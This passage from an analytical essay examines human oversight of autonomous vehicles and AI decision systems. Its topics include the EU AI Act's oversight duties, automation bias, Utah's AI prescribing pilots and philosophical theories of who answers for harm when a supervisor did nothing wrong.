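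### Remote assistants in the United States

American robotaxis also have people in remote centres, but it is mainly the companies that define their role. The SAE standard defines remote assistance as information or advice that a distant human gives a driverless vehicle when it meets a situation it can't manage. In remote driving, the distant human does some or all of the steering and braking.

In 2024, Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, compared its remote assistance service to phoning a friend. When a car's software cannot reliably determine something, such as which lanes are closed at a building site, it sends a question to a human assistant, who looks at the camera images and replies. The assistant can also suggest a route. Waymo said the car takes the advice into account along with its own information and remains in control of the driving throughout.

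Waymo and Cruise had too few remote assistants to watch the road for every car at once. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for roughly 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Some work in the Philippines. Cruise, which has since closed its robotaxi business, had one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars in 2023, and its chief executive said cars were getting remote help 2 to 4 per cent of the time.

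An adviser can still cause an accident. In January 2024 a Waymo car in San Francisco went through a red light after a remote assistant wrongly told it to proceed. A moped rider approaching the junction fell and slid, though the car did not hit him. The assistant made an error in the one task the role involves, so responsibility was not the car's alone, even if the car was in control. The car also contributed by following advice that its own view of the traffic light should have contradicted. German law addresses this by requiring the vehicle to refuse a dangerous manoeuvre, but this works only if the vehicle detects the danger.

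California's rules place the responsibility for traffic violations on the company. Police there used to have nobody to ticket when a driverless car broke a traffic law. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn and had to let it go because their citation forms were designed for human drivers. Since 1 July 2026, officers have been able to issue the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The notice carries no fine, but the manufacturer must report it to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which can restrict or suspend the manufacturer's permit.

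The same rules require companies to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds and to give officers beside a car a way to speak to a remote human. When officials electronically close off an area, companies have two minutes to direct their cars to leave or avoid it. Like the German supervisor's duties, these are duties to respond, but the company owes them. If an assistant ignores a call, the company may lose its permit and she may lose her job.

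## People who oversee AI decisions: the EU AI Act and a Utah pilot

Many people who supervise AI systems check the systems' decisions. For example, a recruiter looks over a shortlist that software has drawn up, or a doctor reads a program's estimate of a patient's risk before choosing a treatment. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires human oversight of the AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for hiring, education, asylum and criminal proceedings, as well as AI in some products that EU safety law already covers. The European Commission has estimated that 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk (Laux and Ruschemeier, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, 2025).

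### What the Act requires

The Act divides the work of oversight between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it professionally under its own authority. When a supermarket chain buys software to rank job applicants, the software company is the provider and the chain is the deployer. The recruiter who checks the rankings is the overseer and works for the deployer.

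Article 14 sets out what the provider must build. People must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use, so that they can prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider has to enable an overseer to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
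- interpret that output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training, and authority, as well as the necessary support". For the recruiter, competence would include knowing what a good store manager does and what counts as discrimination. Her training might include examples of rankings that went wrong. With authority, she could put a rejected applicant back on the list without asking permission, and support would include enough time to do so.

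The Act originally applied these rules to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products a year later. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. On that timetable, neither article applies yet.

### The overseer's own liability

The Act places these duties on companies and other organisations, and providers and deployers pay the fines for breaching them. The recruiter's own duties come from her contract and her employer's instructions. If she approves a shortlist that unlawfully excludes women, national law determines whether she owes anyone compensation and whether her employer may dismiss her. The Commission proposed a directive to make it easier to claim compensation for harm involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

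A deployer can be a single person. A self-employed doctor who buys a diagnostic system is both its deployer and its overseer, and Article 26 applies to her directly.

The Act may still help an employee in a dispute. If the supermarket chain gave the recruiter no training and let managers reverse her corrections, its breach of Article 26 would be good evidence that she could not have done the job properly. That would be harder to argue if the chain had sent her on a one-hour online course and had her sign a form afterwards, even if the course taught her nothing useful.

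### Four conditions for effective oversight

A deployer needs some way to tell whether an overseer can do the job. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) propose four conditions for this, which they derive from the aim of reducing risk.

- **Causal power.** The overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button doesn't count, and neither does a correction that everyone ignores.
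- **Epistemic access.** She knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and to know what would avert it. She doesn't need perfect knowledge.
- **Self-control.** She can decide on a course of action and carry it out. Severe lack of sleep can take this away, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind is bound to wander.
- **Fitting intentions.** She wants to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to the interests of users and others.

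Sterz and colleagues argue that anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for reducing the risk. On their account, an effective overseer is morally responsible in this sense and also has the right intentions. This responsibility is for the task, not for any harm that follows.

The conditions are also a good test of whether an employer has assigned the role fairly. If the recruiter has no power to change the shortlist, or can't find out how the software ranks people, her employer or the software company has given her a job she can't do. She is at fault if she has the power, knowledge and self-control but approves every list because she wants to go home.

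Employers can also undermine an overseer's intentions, so failing the fourth condition doesn't always count against her. For example, an employer might require a written report when someone overrides the system but not when they accept its output. Sterz and colleagues point out that overseers may then leave a doubtful output alone because they expect to have trouble justifying a change. They also describe a personnel manager who has to make the selection process fair and invite only the best candidates. These tasks conflict if the only way to correct an unfair ranking is to invite people who look weaker on paper. A manager who then neglects fairness shares the fault with whoever combined the two tasks.

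Article 14 covers most of these conditions. The ability to override or stop the system gives overseers causal power, and the requirements on understanding and interpretation concern their knowledge. The Act has no direct equivalent of fitting intentions, because it regulates what people do. Article 14 also doesn't mention the system's inputs. If the software never reads cover letters, a recruiter who doesn't know this may assume that it has allowed for a career break explained in one.

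Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions are vague. Effectiveness comes in degrees, and they leave open how much is enough for a given job. This makes the test less useful in borderline cases, but many badly designed roles would clearly fail it. A recruiter who has to approve 600 rejections in an eight-hour day has 48 seconds for each, which is hardly enough to read a CV.

### Who can prevent automation bias

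Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output instead of looking for information and weighing it. Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. The article requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of this bias.

Psychologists have linked automation bias to the design of the screen and the way it presents information, which the provider controls, but also to tiredness, workload, training and the overseer's accountability for results, which depend far more on the employer. Yet Article 14 places the duty to enable awareness of the bias only on the provider, and Article 26 doesn't mention the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier propose reading the two articles together, so that "necessary" training and support include whatever the employer can do to make overseers aware of the bias. This reading is plausible,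 though a court could reject it.

They also worry that providers will try to meet the duty just by adding a warning to the instructions. They think this would not be enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. The Volvo class gives this concern some support because it did not clearly reduce crashes, though it covered the car's limits and not drivers' own tendency to rely on the car.

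It is hard to prove that an overseer relies too much on the system. An overseer who always agrees with it may be careless, or the system may be very good. The dairy operator, for instance, was right to obey every alert. A single decision is therefore weak evidence of over-reliance. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the training materials or check time stamps for signs that the overseer was not paying attention.

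It may also be unclear what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier adapt an example in which the provider of a hiring system promises to select people from minority groups at no less than 80 per cent of the rate for the most successful group. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system invites four men and three women. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, so the system has missed its target. But inviting one more woman would make the rates equal, so a recruiter could reasonably conclude that nothing was wrong. The recruiter also has to follow EU discrimination law, which has relied more on context than on fixed percentages. If a rejected woman later complains, a court would have to decide what a fair shortlist would have looked like before it could decide that the recruiter deferred too much to the software.

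Efforts to reduce the bias can go too far. A provider that fears a fine might design its system to encourage overseers to reject the output, and some of the rejected outputs will have been correct. Those errors harm the employer and the applicants who lose a place they should have had. Alternatively, the recruiter can form her own opinion before she sees the ranking. This makes it easier for her to judge the software independently, but it takes up much of the time the software was supposed to save.

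### Approving a decision or correcting it

A recruiter might have to approve each rejection before the software sends it, or the software might send rejections automatically unless she stops them. Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that these roles differ in kind. In the first, the process can't produce a decision without her. They compare this role to a gate and use it to define the common phrase "human in the loop". In the second, the process runs by default and she can only correct it. They compare this role to a switch and call it "human on the loop".

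By this definition, Vasquez had a corrective role in Tempe, because the car drove whether or not she acted. A German technical supervisor is a necessary step when a vehicle waits for her to approve a manoeuvre. The same person can have both roles in different parts of a job.

Baum and Laux describe causal roles and leave liability aside, but a person's causal role affects what they can answer for. When the recruiter must approve every rejection, she is one of the causes of each. She isn't necessarily to blame for every bad one, because a careful recruiter with the same information might have approved some of them too. When she can only correct the software, the rejections she leaves alone would have gone out without her. She can answer for failing to stop one only if it was her job to check it and she had time to act.

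Someone who reviews decisions after they have taken effect can be held responsible for even less. A recruiter can't undo last month's rejections by reviewing a monthly log. But if she fails to notice in the log that the software has been rejecting everyone over 50, she can share the blame for the people it rejects next month.

Douer and Meyer's calculations suggested that, given the same information and enough time, a person has as much influence with a veto as with a required approval. Required approval can therefore look like a stronger safeguard than it is. An employer that replaces a veto with a required signature may catch no more mistakes, while making the signer appear responsible for all of them.

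Baum and Laux apply this point to EU law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and lawyers widely read it as requiring a human in the decision process. Someone who clicks "approve" without thinking could satisfy that wording. A well-prepared person with a corrective role might protect people better.

Baum and Laux go further and define human oversight as a corrective role. That fits the AI Act less well, because Article 14 specifically mentions systems that give recommendations "for decisions to be taken by natural persons". Lawmakers probably had in mind overseers like the recruiter who makes the final choice. But Baum and Laux are right that deciding and correcting are hard to combine, since it is hard to judge a process critically while being part of it. They suggest adding a more independent person who looks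 for patterns across many decisions.

### The diabetes predictor and the liability sink

Ryan and colleagues, the York group that mapped the Tempe crash, used the same notation for an AI system they are developing for patients with type 2 diabetes. The system predicts whether a patient has a high or low risk of developing a related condition, or of an event such as a heart attack, within six months. During a consultation, the doctor sees the prediction and the factors that influenced it most, such as body mass index. The doctor is free to disregard the prediction, which the developers intend as an independent second opinion.

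The researchers used an example in which no patient had been harmed, and asked how each person's task could go wrong and who would then have to deal with the problem. For instance, the training data might include too few patients from a certain population. The developer can compensate for only some gaps and can't test every combination of patient characteristics, so the system may give a misleading prediction that leads the doctor to choose the wrong treatment. Faults in the software tools used to build the system could mislead her in the same way.

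For many of these problems, the proposed remedy is for the doctor to talk to the patient, consult the explanation, follow the patient's progress and give priority to her own expertise. This makes consultations longer and could overload her. The explanation may not help much, because some factors could have a similar influence whether the predicted risk is high or low.

Ryan and colleagues fear that the doctor could become a "liability sink", someone who takes the blame for outputs she did not create and may not understand well enough. In their model, a developer who fails to check the data properly is morally responsible for the poor training, but the doctor would probably be held accountable for the wrong diagnosis. The term describes much the same pattern as Elish's moral crumple zone, but here the developers are describing a risk in their own product before anyone has been hurt.

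Safety paperwork could make the imbalance worse. Developers of medical systems usually write a safety case, a document setting out evidence that the system is acceptably safe. Ryan and colleagues note that a developer can use it to show diligence after an accident, and that it may be unfair to blame a diligent developer. A doctor has no comparable document to show that she gave an AI prediction the right weight during a short appointment.

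Suppose the system predicts a low risk for a man from a population poorly represented in the data. The doctor sends him home without changing his treatment, and a month later he has a heart attack. By Sterz and colleagues' test, she had causal power, because she could have ignored the prediction. It is more doubtful that she knew enough. If nobody had told her about the gap in the data, she had no particular reason to distrust this prediction.

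Whether she deserves blame then depends on what else she knew. If he had told her about chest pains, a competent doctor would have acted on them whatever the software predicted. If his symptoms and test results gave no warning, she would probably have sent him home without the software too, and she fails neither her duty nor the difference test. The case is hardest if she would have ordered another test had the software's prediction not reassured her. The software has then made her decision worse, and she may deserve some blame for trusting it. The developer deserves more if it knew about the gap and did not tell her.

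Long use could weaken her ability to notice such errors. Baum and Laux describe a hospital doctor who comes to rely partly on an early-warning system's predictions to judge which patients are in danger. The doctor can still override the system, but her judgement is no longer fully independent of it.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026, Utah let an AI system from the company Nolla Health begin issuing new prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of oversight by physicians. They approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin.

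Suppose the system prescribes a cream to a woman whose form lists an allergy to one of its ingredients, and she develops a painful rash. The date the patient signed up determines what a physician can be responsible for.

| Stage | The physician's role | What the physician can answer for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First 100 patients | A necessary step | Approving the cream, if a careful reading of the form would have revealed the allergy |
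| Up to the 500th patient | Review after the decision | Missing the allergy during the review, and any harm that a prompt call to the patient would have prevented |
| After the 500th patient | Weekly checks on a sample | Missing the allergy if this case is in the sample, or missing a pattern of such errors |

In the last stage, physicians may never see most patients' prescriptions. Suppose the system writes 200 prescriptions a week, four of them are wrong, and a physician checks 20 at random. The physician has about a 35 per cent chance of checking at least one of the four. Over four weeks the chance rises to about 82 per cent, but by then 16 patients have received a wrong prescription. Sampling is a reasonable way to find a recurring fault, but it gives an individual patient little protection. If the woman's case was not in the sample and no pattern had emerged, no physician has breached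 a duty to her.

Utah's twelve-month contract with Nolla, the *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), assigns the company role responsibility by making it "fully responsible" for monitoring, operating and maintaining the service. A separate clause forbids the company to disclaim or limit its legal liability to users for harm resulting from the AI's outputs. Patients who suffer physical harm can still seek any legal remedy that the agreement does not expressly waive.

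These clauses apply equally at every stage of review, so the company can't escape a claim by pointing out that a physician approved the prescription. They don't guarantee that the woman with the rash gets paid, because she still needs grounds for a claim under ordinary law, such as negligence.

The physicians' position is less clear, because the clauses on responsibility and disclaimers concern the company. A physician who carelessly approves a prescription in the first stage can presumably be sued for malpractice, just as if she had written it herself. In the second stage, a claim would have to concern the review, and in the third there may be no physician to sue. Liability should therefore shift towards the company as oversight loosens. However, Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, said courts had not worked out liability for AI prescribing, mostly because nobody had asked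 them to, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*.

### A physician's name on the AI's prescription

In an earlier Utah pilot, a physician can remain formally responsible for decisions they no longer take part in. The pilot lets an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for about 190 medications. Drug Topics (2026) reported that a physician had to review each of the first 250 requests before the prescription could go to a pharmacy. In later phases the AI decides by itself, but the prescription still lists a Doctronic physician as the prescriber.

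Drug Topics also reported that Doctronic had acknowledged that it and its physicians were liable for problems with the AI's prescriptions. For the physicians, this comes close to a pure liability sink. A physician who never sees a renewal lacks both the knowledge and the causal power to prevent a mistake in it. She may have agreed to the arrangement, and the company's insurance may pay any damages, but neither is a reason to blame her for the mistake.

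Mello noted that Doctronic's public terms of service disclaimed liability for harm from its products, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Nolla's agreement forbids such terms. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the Doctronic pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The consumer group Public Citizen backed the board's call to suspend the pilot. In its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), the group objected that clinicians remain liable while AI health companies try to avoid equivalent accountability.

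Utah is now considering permanent rules. On 24 November 2026 the state's AI office published a draft law that sorts clinical AI by when, if ever, a clinician reviews its actions (Nonalgorithmic, *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement*, 2026). An assistive system takes no clinical action until a licensed provider makes an "affirmative decision". A directive system acts first, under an approved written protocol, and a provider reviews the action later. An integrated autonomous system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review.

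Nolla's three stages correspond roughly to these three classes. But under the draft, a review is meaningful only if a clinician assesses each output for the particular patient before the patient receives it. A physician who approved all of the first 100 prescriptions without reading the patients' forms would not meet that standard, even though no prescription could go out without her approval. Nonalgorithmic reports that the draft would also hold the company responsible as a provider and would not protect it from malpractice claims. The legislature could take up the proposal in 2027, and the AI office has invited comments on it.

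## Who answers for harm when the supervisor did nothing wrong

Suppose the attendant on the hospital shuttle is doing everything her employer asked. She is early in her shift, her phone is in her bag, and her thumb is on the stop button. The shuttle's software mistakes a reflection in a puddle for an obstacle and swerves towards a man standing against a wall 3 metres away. At 15 km/h the shuttle reaches him in about 0.7 seconds, less than half the time an alert person needs to press the button. She presses it too late, and the man dies. No such mistake had occurred in months of testing, and neither the manufacturer nor her employer had particular reason to expect one.

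The attendant did her duty, and nobody else in her position could have saved the man, so she isn't to blame. But his widow has lost her husband and his income, and it would be strange to tell her that nobody has to answer for his death. Philosophers have proposed several ways someone could answer for such a death, and most don't require anyone to have been at fault.

### Sharing the cost of a risk

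In *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, the Munich philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin ask whether users of self-driving cars could have a duty to watch the road and intervene. They accept such a duty as long as it prevents accidents. If the cars cut accidents by 15 per cent and watchful users cut deaths by another 15 per cent, users would seem morally obliged to watch. But the duty covers only dangers that a user can reasonably anticipate and react to in time.

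Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin doubt that people could fulfil a duty to intervene and prevent accidents once the cars drive better than humans. Between 2005 and 2009, cars in Germany had about one injury accident for every 1.46 million kilometres. If self-driving cars had one every 2 million, a motorist who covers 13,000 kilometres a year would wait an average of about 150 years for the accident she is supposed to prevent. As the software improves, unnecessary interventions might also cause more accidents than useful ones prevent. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin call it defamation to blame a user publicly for a death she had no real chance to prevent. The attendant had no such chance when the shuttle swerved, though her duty to intervene still makes sense when people are in plain view on a crossing ahead.

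They propose that all users share the cost of crashes that users can't prevent. Driving puts other people at risk even when the driver is careful. Everyone who uses a self-driving car takes much the same risk, so the user whose car happens to kill someone has done nothing that the others haven't done. None of them deserves blame, but they all take part in a practice that harms outsiders, so they should pay for that harm together. A tax or compulsory insurance could collect the money, perhaps based partly on distance travelled.

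Suppose 10,000 shuttles each cover 20,000 kilometres a year and injure someone once every 2 million kilometres, with losses averaging 50,000 euros. That makes 100 accidents and 5 million euros a year, or 500 euros per shuttle. The widow is paid whichever shuttle was involved, much as she would be under German keeper liability. The attendant shouldn't have to contribute, though. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin were thinking of motorists, who choose to use a car and benefit from the trip, whereas here the employer chose to run the shuttle and profits from it.

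In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2017), the philosopher of technology Sven Nyholm doubts that a shared fund would satisfy people. He cites John Danaher's idea of a "retribution gap". When someone dies, people usually want to punish an individual, but punishing a robot makes no sense, and perhaps no human deserves it either. Many people would find a tax or an insurance payment a poor substitute for punishment.

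That is probably true, but, as in the argument about defamation, the widow's wish to see someone punished doesn't make anyone deserve punishment. She has a much better claim to an investigation and an honest explanation, and a fund that only pays her provides neither. A flat premium would also give the manufacturer no reason to fix the software. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin would therefore leave manufacturers with some liability, but not enough to make them abandon a technology that could save lives. They would not protect a company that knowingly sold a dangerous car because fixing it was too expensive, which they say happened with the Ford Pinto.

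### Whether anyone is in control

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. He was concerned with machines that learn as they operate, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can fully predict what they will do. People are normally responsible only for what they can control and know enough about. *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (Porter, 2021) describes the worry that no human meets these two conditions for such a machine.

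In 2007, Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about who is responsible for what autonomous weapons do. The programmers can't fully predict what the weapon will do, and the commanding officers' orders don't fully determine it. There is no point in punishing the weapon itself, because it can't suffer.

The same could be said of the shuttle. Its engineers trained the software on millions of images and could not have listed every reflection that might cause an error. The employer knew less than the engineers, and the attendant had 0.7 seconds to react.

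Nyholm thinks such gaps are rarer than people fear, because the arguments for them depend on treating the machine as if it acted on its own. He grants that a self-driving car has a fairly sophisticated kind of agency, since it pursues goals, follows traffic rules, and defers to people who can stop it or change its software. But it can't discuss the reasons for its actions or take responsibility for them.

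He compares the car to a small child. A child who plays with her toys while her parents watch is acting on her own initiative. If a parent tells her to rake the leaves and watches to see that she does it properly, the two are acting together, even though the child does most of the work. A car that takes someone shopping is more like the child with the rake, because people chose the destination and the rules. In joint action of this kind, responsibility lies with whoever initiates, supervises and manages it, just as an adult who gets a child to rob a bank answers for the robbery.

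On this view, unpredictability alone doesn't create a responsibility gap. Someone who uses a dangerous device controlled by a randomising algorithm can be responsible for the harm it does because they knew they couldn't predict what it would do. Nyholm accepts that a gap could arise if people completely lost control of a machine, or if a military robot appeared from nowhere and joined a battle.

### The driver or the manufacturer

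If responsibility lies with whoever manages the machine, it matters who that is. Nyholm contrasts how two companies reacted to crashes in 2016. In February a Google test car hit a bus in California, and Google said it bore "some responsibility". After the fatal Autopilot crash in Florida that May, Tesla said the customer was "always in control and responsible". Both companies promised to improve their technology.

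Nyholm finds some sense in both positions. He holds a person responsible if they actively supervise the car and would take over if necessary, and the makers responsible if they monitor the car and keep updating it until it drives as they think it should. But both descriptions can fit the same car, with the owner deciding where to go and the manufacturer deciding how the car gets there. Nyholm leaves this case open but suggests five questions for deciding it, which the table applies to the shuttle.

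| Question | Answer for the shuttle |
| --- | --- |
| Who supervises and controls it while it drives itself? | The attendant on each trip, and her employer overall |
| Who can start it, take over or stop it? | The attendant can stop it. Her employer can take it out of service. |
| Whose preferences does its driving style follow? | The manufacturer's |
| Who is better placed to observe how it behaves? | The attendant sees one shuttle. The manufacturer can collect data from all of them. |
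| Who understands how it works, at least in outline? | The manufacturer, and her employer to some extent |

The attendant appears in three of the five answers, but none of her powers could have helped the man. The real managers in this death are the manufacturer, which decided when the shuttle should swerve and can change this in every shuttle it has sold, and the employer, which decided to run a shuttle along a path beside a wall. A motorist would be somewhat more of a manager than the attendant, because a motorist chooses the trip and whether to switch the system on, but even a motorist doesn't decide how the car reacts to a puddle.

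The bank robbery comparison is misleading in one respect, because the adult deserves blame for intending a crime, whereas nobody intended the swerve. Suppose instead that the child who is raking leaves suddenly flings the rake over the fence and injures a neighbour, while her father watches from across the lawn. Most people would expect him to apologise and pay for the treatment, but few would blame him if she had never done anything like it. So someone who directs another's actions can have to answer for the harm without being to blame for it. If people forget this, calling the attendant a "supervisor" is enough to make them blame her for the swerve, which turns her into a moral crumple zone.

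Nyholm can accept most of this. He asks who is "most responsible", which needn't mean who deserves blame, and he points out that many responsibilities come from owning something or having a role, not from direct control. So he and Matthias disagree less than it seems. There may well be no one to blame for the swerve, since everyone took reasonable care, but there are still people responsible for investigating it, paying the widow and fixing the software.

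### Delegating a task

Porter, one of the York researchers who mapped the Tempe crash, follows the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon in separating these two kinds of responsibility. An outcome can be attributable to someone without that person being blameworthy for it. She argues that when people delegate a task to a machine, the harm it does is attributable to them, even if they no longer have control or knowledge when it happens. These people include those who design and approve the system as well as those who give it a task on the ground.

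In one example, Jacinta is riding in her self-driving car when a child runs out from behind some parked cars. Striped shadows from a row of trees delay the sensors, and the car prompts Jacinta to take over too late for her to do so. The child's injury is attributable to Jacinta because she delegated the driving, and also to the people who developed and approved the car.

None of them is necessarily blameworthy. They would be if they had been negligent, if they had considered only the size and likelihood of the risk and ignored moral values, or if the purpose of using the car didn't justify the risk to others. A shuttle that carries frail patients across a hospital site is therefore easier to defend than one that drives around displaying advertisements.

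This approach gives a convincing answer for the attendant, who delegated nothing. Her employer gave most of a human driver's job to a machine and hired her to do the rest. It is harder to see why the injury should be attributable to Jacinta, since she had no more chance of preventing it than the attendant had. Porter has to answer that Jacinta chose to hand over the driving, which makes Myrtle's actions attributable to her in a way that a stranger's driving is not. That seems plausible, but it depends on the idea that an outcome can be attributable to someone whose choice was perfectly reasonable.

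### Owning outcomes without being at fault

Tony Honoré defended that idea in *Responsibility and Fault* (1999). According to Budyonny's summary in *Book Review* (2000), intervening in the world, whether by acting or by failing to act, is enough to make us responsible for what results, even if we were not at fault. The political philosopher David Miller later developed a similar view. Both argue partly that people take credit for successes that owe a good deal to luck, so to be consistent they should also accept responsibility for their unlucky failures.

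In Miller's example, a gardener lights a bonfire with all the usual precautions, and sparks set fire to a neighbour's shed. The gardener took a reasonable risk and doesn't deserve blame, but should still pay for the shed. Honoré describes such choices as implicit bets. Zellentin (2018), in *Outcome Responsibility*, explains that someone makes such a bet only if they could and should have considered the risk. If a woman waiting at the traffic lights in a vintage dress reminds a passing driver of his lost love and he crashes, she has not made such a bet.

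The manufacturer and the employer both gambled on the shuttle, knowing that driving software sometimes makes mistakes and that those mistakes can kill. They couldn't have predicted the puddle, just as the gardener couldn't have predicted which spark would reach the shed. At most, the attendant gambled that she would react as quickly as an ordinary person, and she did.

Honoré also requires any system that makes people pay for harm without fault to be impartial, reciprocal and beneficial over time to those it covers. Making the employer pay could meet all three conditions, but making the attendant pay would fail at least the last, because she would risk financial ruin for an hourly wage.

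Both philosophers would hold an unusually clumsy person responsible for breaking a vase in a glass shop, just as they would anyone else, partly because people want others to treat them as competent. The legal philosopher Stephen Perry asks why that wish should justify a general practice of holding people responsible. Zellentin replies with Joseph Raz's idea that everyone has a "domain of secure competence", the things they can normally count on themselves to do, such as walking or setting a table. Even there, people sometimes stumble or drop a glass. These failures are still theirs because human agency is fallible, but they don't reflect badly on anyone's character. A seizure is different because it suspends a person's powers altogether.

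This helps distinguish two versions of the attendant's case. If she had had three seconds but fumbled and missed the button, the failure would have been hers, even if nobody could fairly blame her for it. In the actual case, none of her abilities failed, because stopping a shuttle within 0.7 seconds was outside her domain of secure competence and everyone else's.

### Is failing to stop a machine something one does?

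Honoré's theory counts failures to act, but it doesn't cover the attendant, because she could have done nothing more to stop the shuttle from swerving. If failing to prevent something unpreventable counted as conduct, it would also count for the passengers behind her and for a nurse watching from a window.

Unlike the nurse, the attendant had a duty to stop the shuttle, but that duty doesn't make the swerve something she did. She was required to press the button if the shuttle failed to slow for someone, and she did that as quickly as people can. Her duty would make a difference if she had failed to act when she could. If she and the nurse both saw the shuttle roll slowly towards a man, and both could press a stop button, her failure to press it would be much more serious than the nurse's.

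A better argument is that she started the shuttle that morning. Adams quotes an example from Honoré in which a driver runs over someone who darted into the road and was entirely to blame. The driver must still stop, call an ambulance and help. The attendant's connection to the death is weaker, since she only started the shuttle on her employer's instructions and it steered itself. That connection is too weak to make her pay the man's widow, but it does require her to call for help, stay with him and tell investigators what she saw, most of which her job would require anyway.

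### Why the employer should pay

Adams, who gave the example of a building contractor answering for a delay that wasn't his fault, offers another reason to hold the employer responsible. Owning or managing something dangerous can make someone responsible for the harm it does, even without a promise or a contract. Other people can tolerate the owner's freedom to run the risk because the owner is ready to bear some of the loss when things go wrong.

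It would also be unfair to make the attendant answer for the shuttle's accidents while her employer kept the profits. Honoré holds that whoever stands to gain from an uncertain situation, and has some control over it or chose to enter it, should also bear its losses. Adams compares the alternative to a bet on the terms "Heads, I win; Tails, you lose". The attendant would be on the losing side of that bet, because she earns the same wage whether the shuttle carries 20 passengers a day or 200.

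The argument still works if the attendant makes a small mistake. Employers commonly have to compensate workers who injure themselves in a moment of carelessness. Adams thinks this is fair because everyone slips up sometimes, and it is usually the employer's project that makes the slip so harmful. He extends the point to anyone whose activity makes ordinary mistakes much more harmful. A pedestrian can look at a bird for a second without hurting anyone, but if the attendant does the same and someone dies, that is largely because her employer put her in charge of a moving vehicle.

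One puddle could bankrupt a small charity that runs a shuttle with great care. Adams's answer to this worry is insurance, in which the owner of a risk pays someone else to take over much of it. He concludes that this isn't like paying a bribe to escape punishment, because nobody is being punished.

In practice, the widow would receive much the same payment as from the shared fund, but for a different reason. If every user is equally responsible for the risk, no particular user owes her anything beyond a premium. On Adams's account, the employer is responsible for this outcome and so also owes her an explanation and an apology, even if an insurer pays.

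### The attendant's regret

How the attendant should feel is a separate question. In 1976 the British philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver feels what Williams called agent-regret, which differs from a spectator's sorrow because it concerns his own part in what happened. His friends will rightly tell him that it wasn't his fault, but they would find it disturbing if he agreed at once and carried on with his day.

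The attendant was not driving, so her position is somewhere between the lorry driver's and a spectator's. Adams discusses a closer comparison from Thomas Nagel, in which a man tries to rescue someone from a burning building and accidentally drops him from a twelfth-floor window. We expect the rescuer to feel terrible about his own role as well as about the death. Adams explains that anyone who attempts a rescue should want very much to succeed personally, and this desire makes failure painful. The attendant's job was to protect people on the path. Her regret suggests that she took the job seriously, and it isn't evidence that she did it badly.

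Should a supervisor who did nothing wrong still do something about the harm? Wolf (2001), in *The Moral of Moral Luck*, describes a virtue without a name, that of taking somewhat more responsibility for one's actions and their consequences than an impartial observer would assign. Someone with this virtue offers to pay for a vase she broke even if it is unclear whether she was at fault. Wolf thinks the virtue is partly a kind of generosity and partly a matter of "psychic health", since people who identify only with what they fully control cut themselves off from the world and from others. Like other virtues, it has a right amount, and a person can take on too much responsibility.

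The philosopher David Enoch explains the same feeling differently in *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency* (2011), which distinguishes being responsible from taking responsibility. People are responsible for their own actions whether they like it or not. They can't become responsible for Thomas Jefferson's ownership of slaves, because it is too far from anything they do. Enoch calls the area between these a "penumbra". It may include the acts of their young children or their country, and the consequences of their own actions that they didn't control. People aren't responsible for these things, but they can become responsible by choosing to, and sometimes they have a moral duty to do so.

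A supervised machine seems to belong in this penumbra, for much the same reason that Nyholm compared it to a child. If the attendant visits the widow and promises to make sure the investigators hear about the puddle, she shows a virtue on Wolf's view. On Enoch's view, she also takes on an obligation that the widow may hold her to.

Voyiakis (2020) raises objections to both views in *Moral luck, responsibility, and systems of tort liability*. One is that good institutions may leave people with less responsibility to take on. If a public scheme compensates the widow and an inquiry establishes what happened, the attendant may not need to do more. Her taking responsibility could even do harm if everyone then treats the case as closed and nobody looks at the software.

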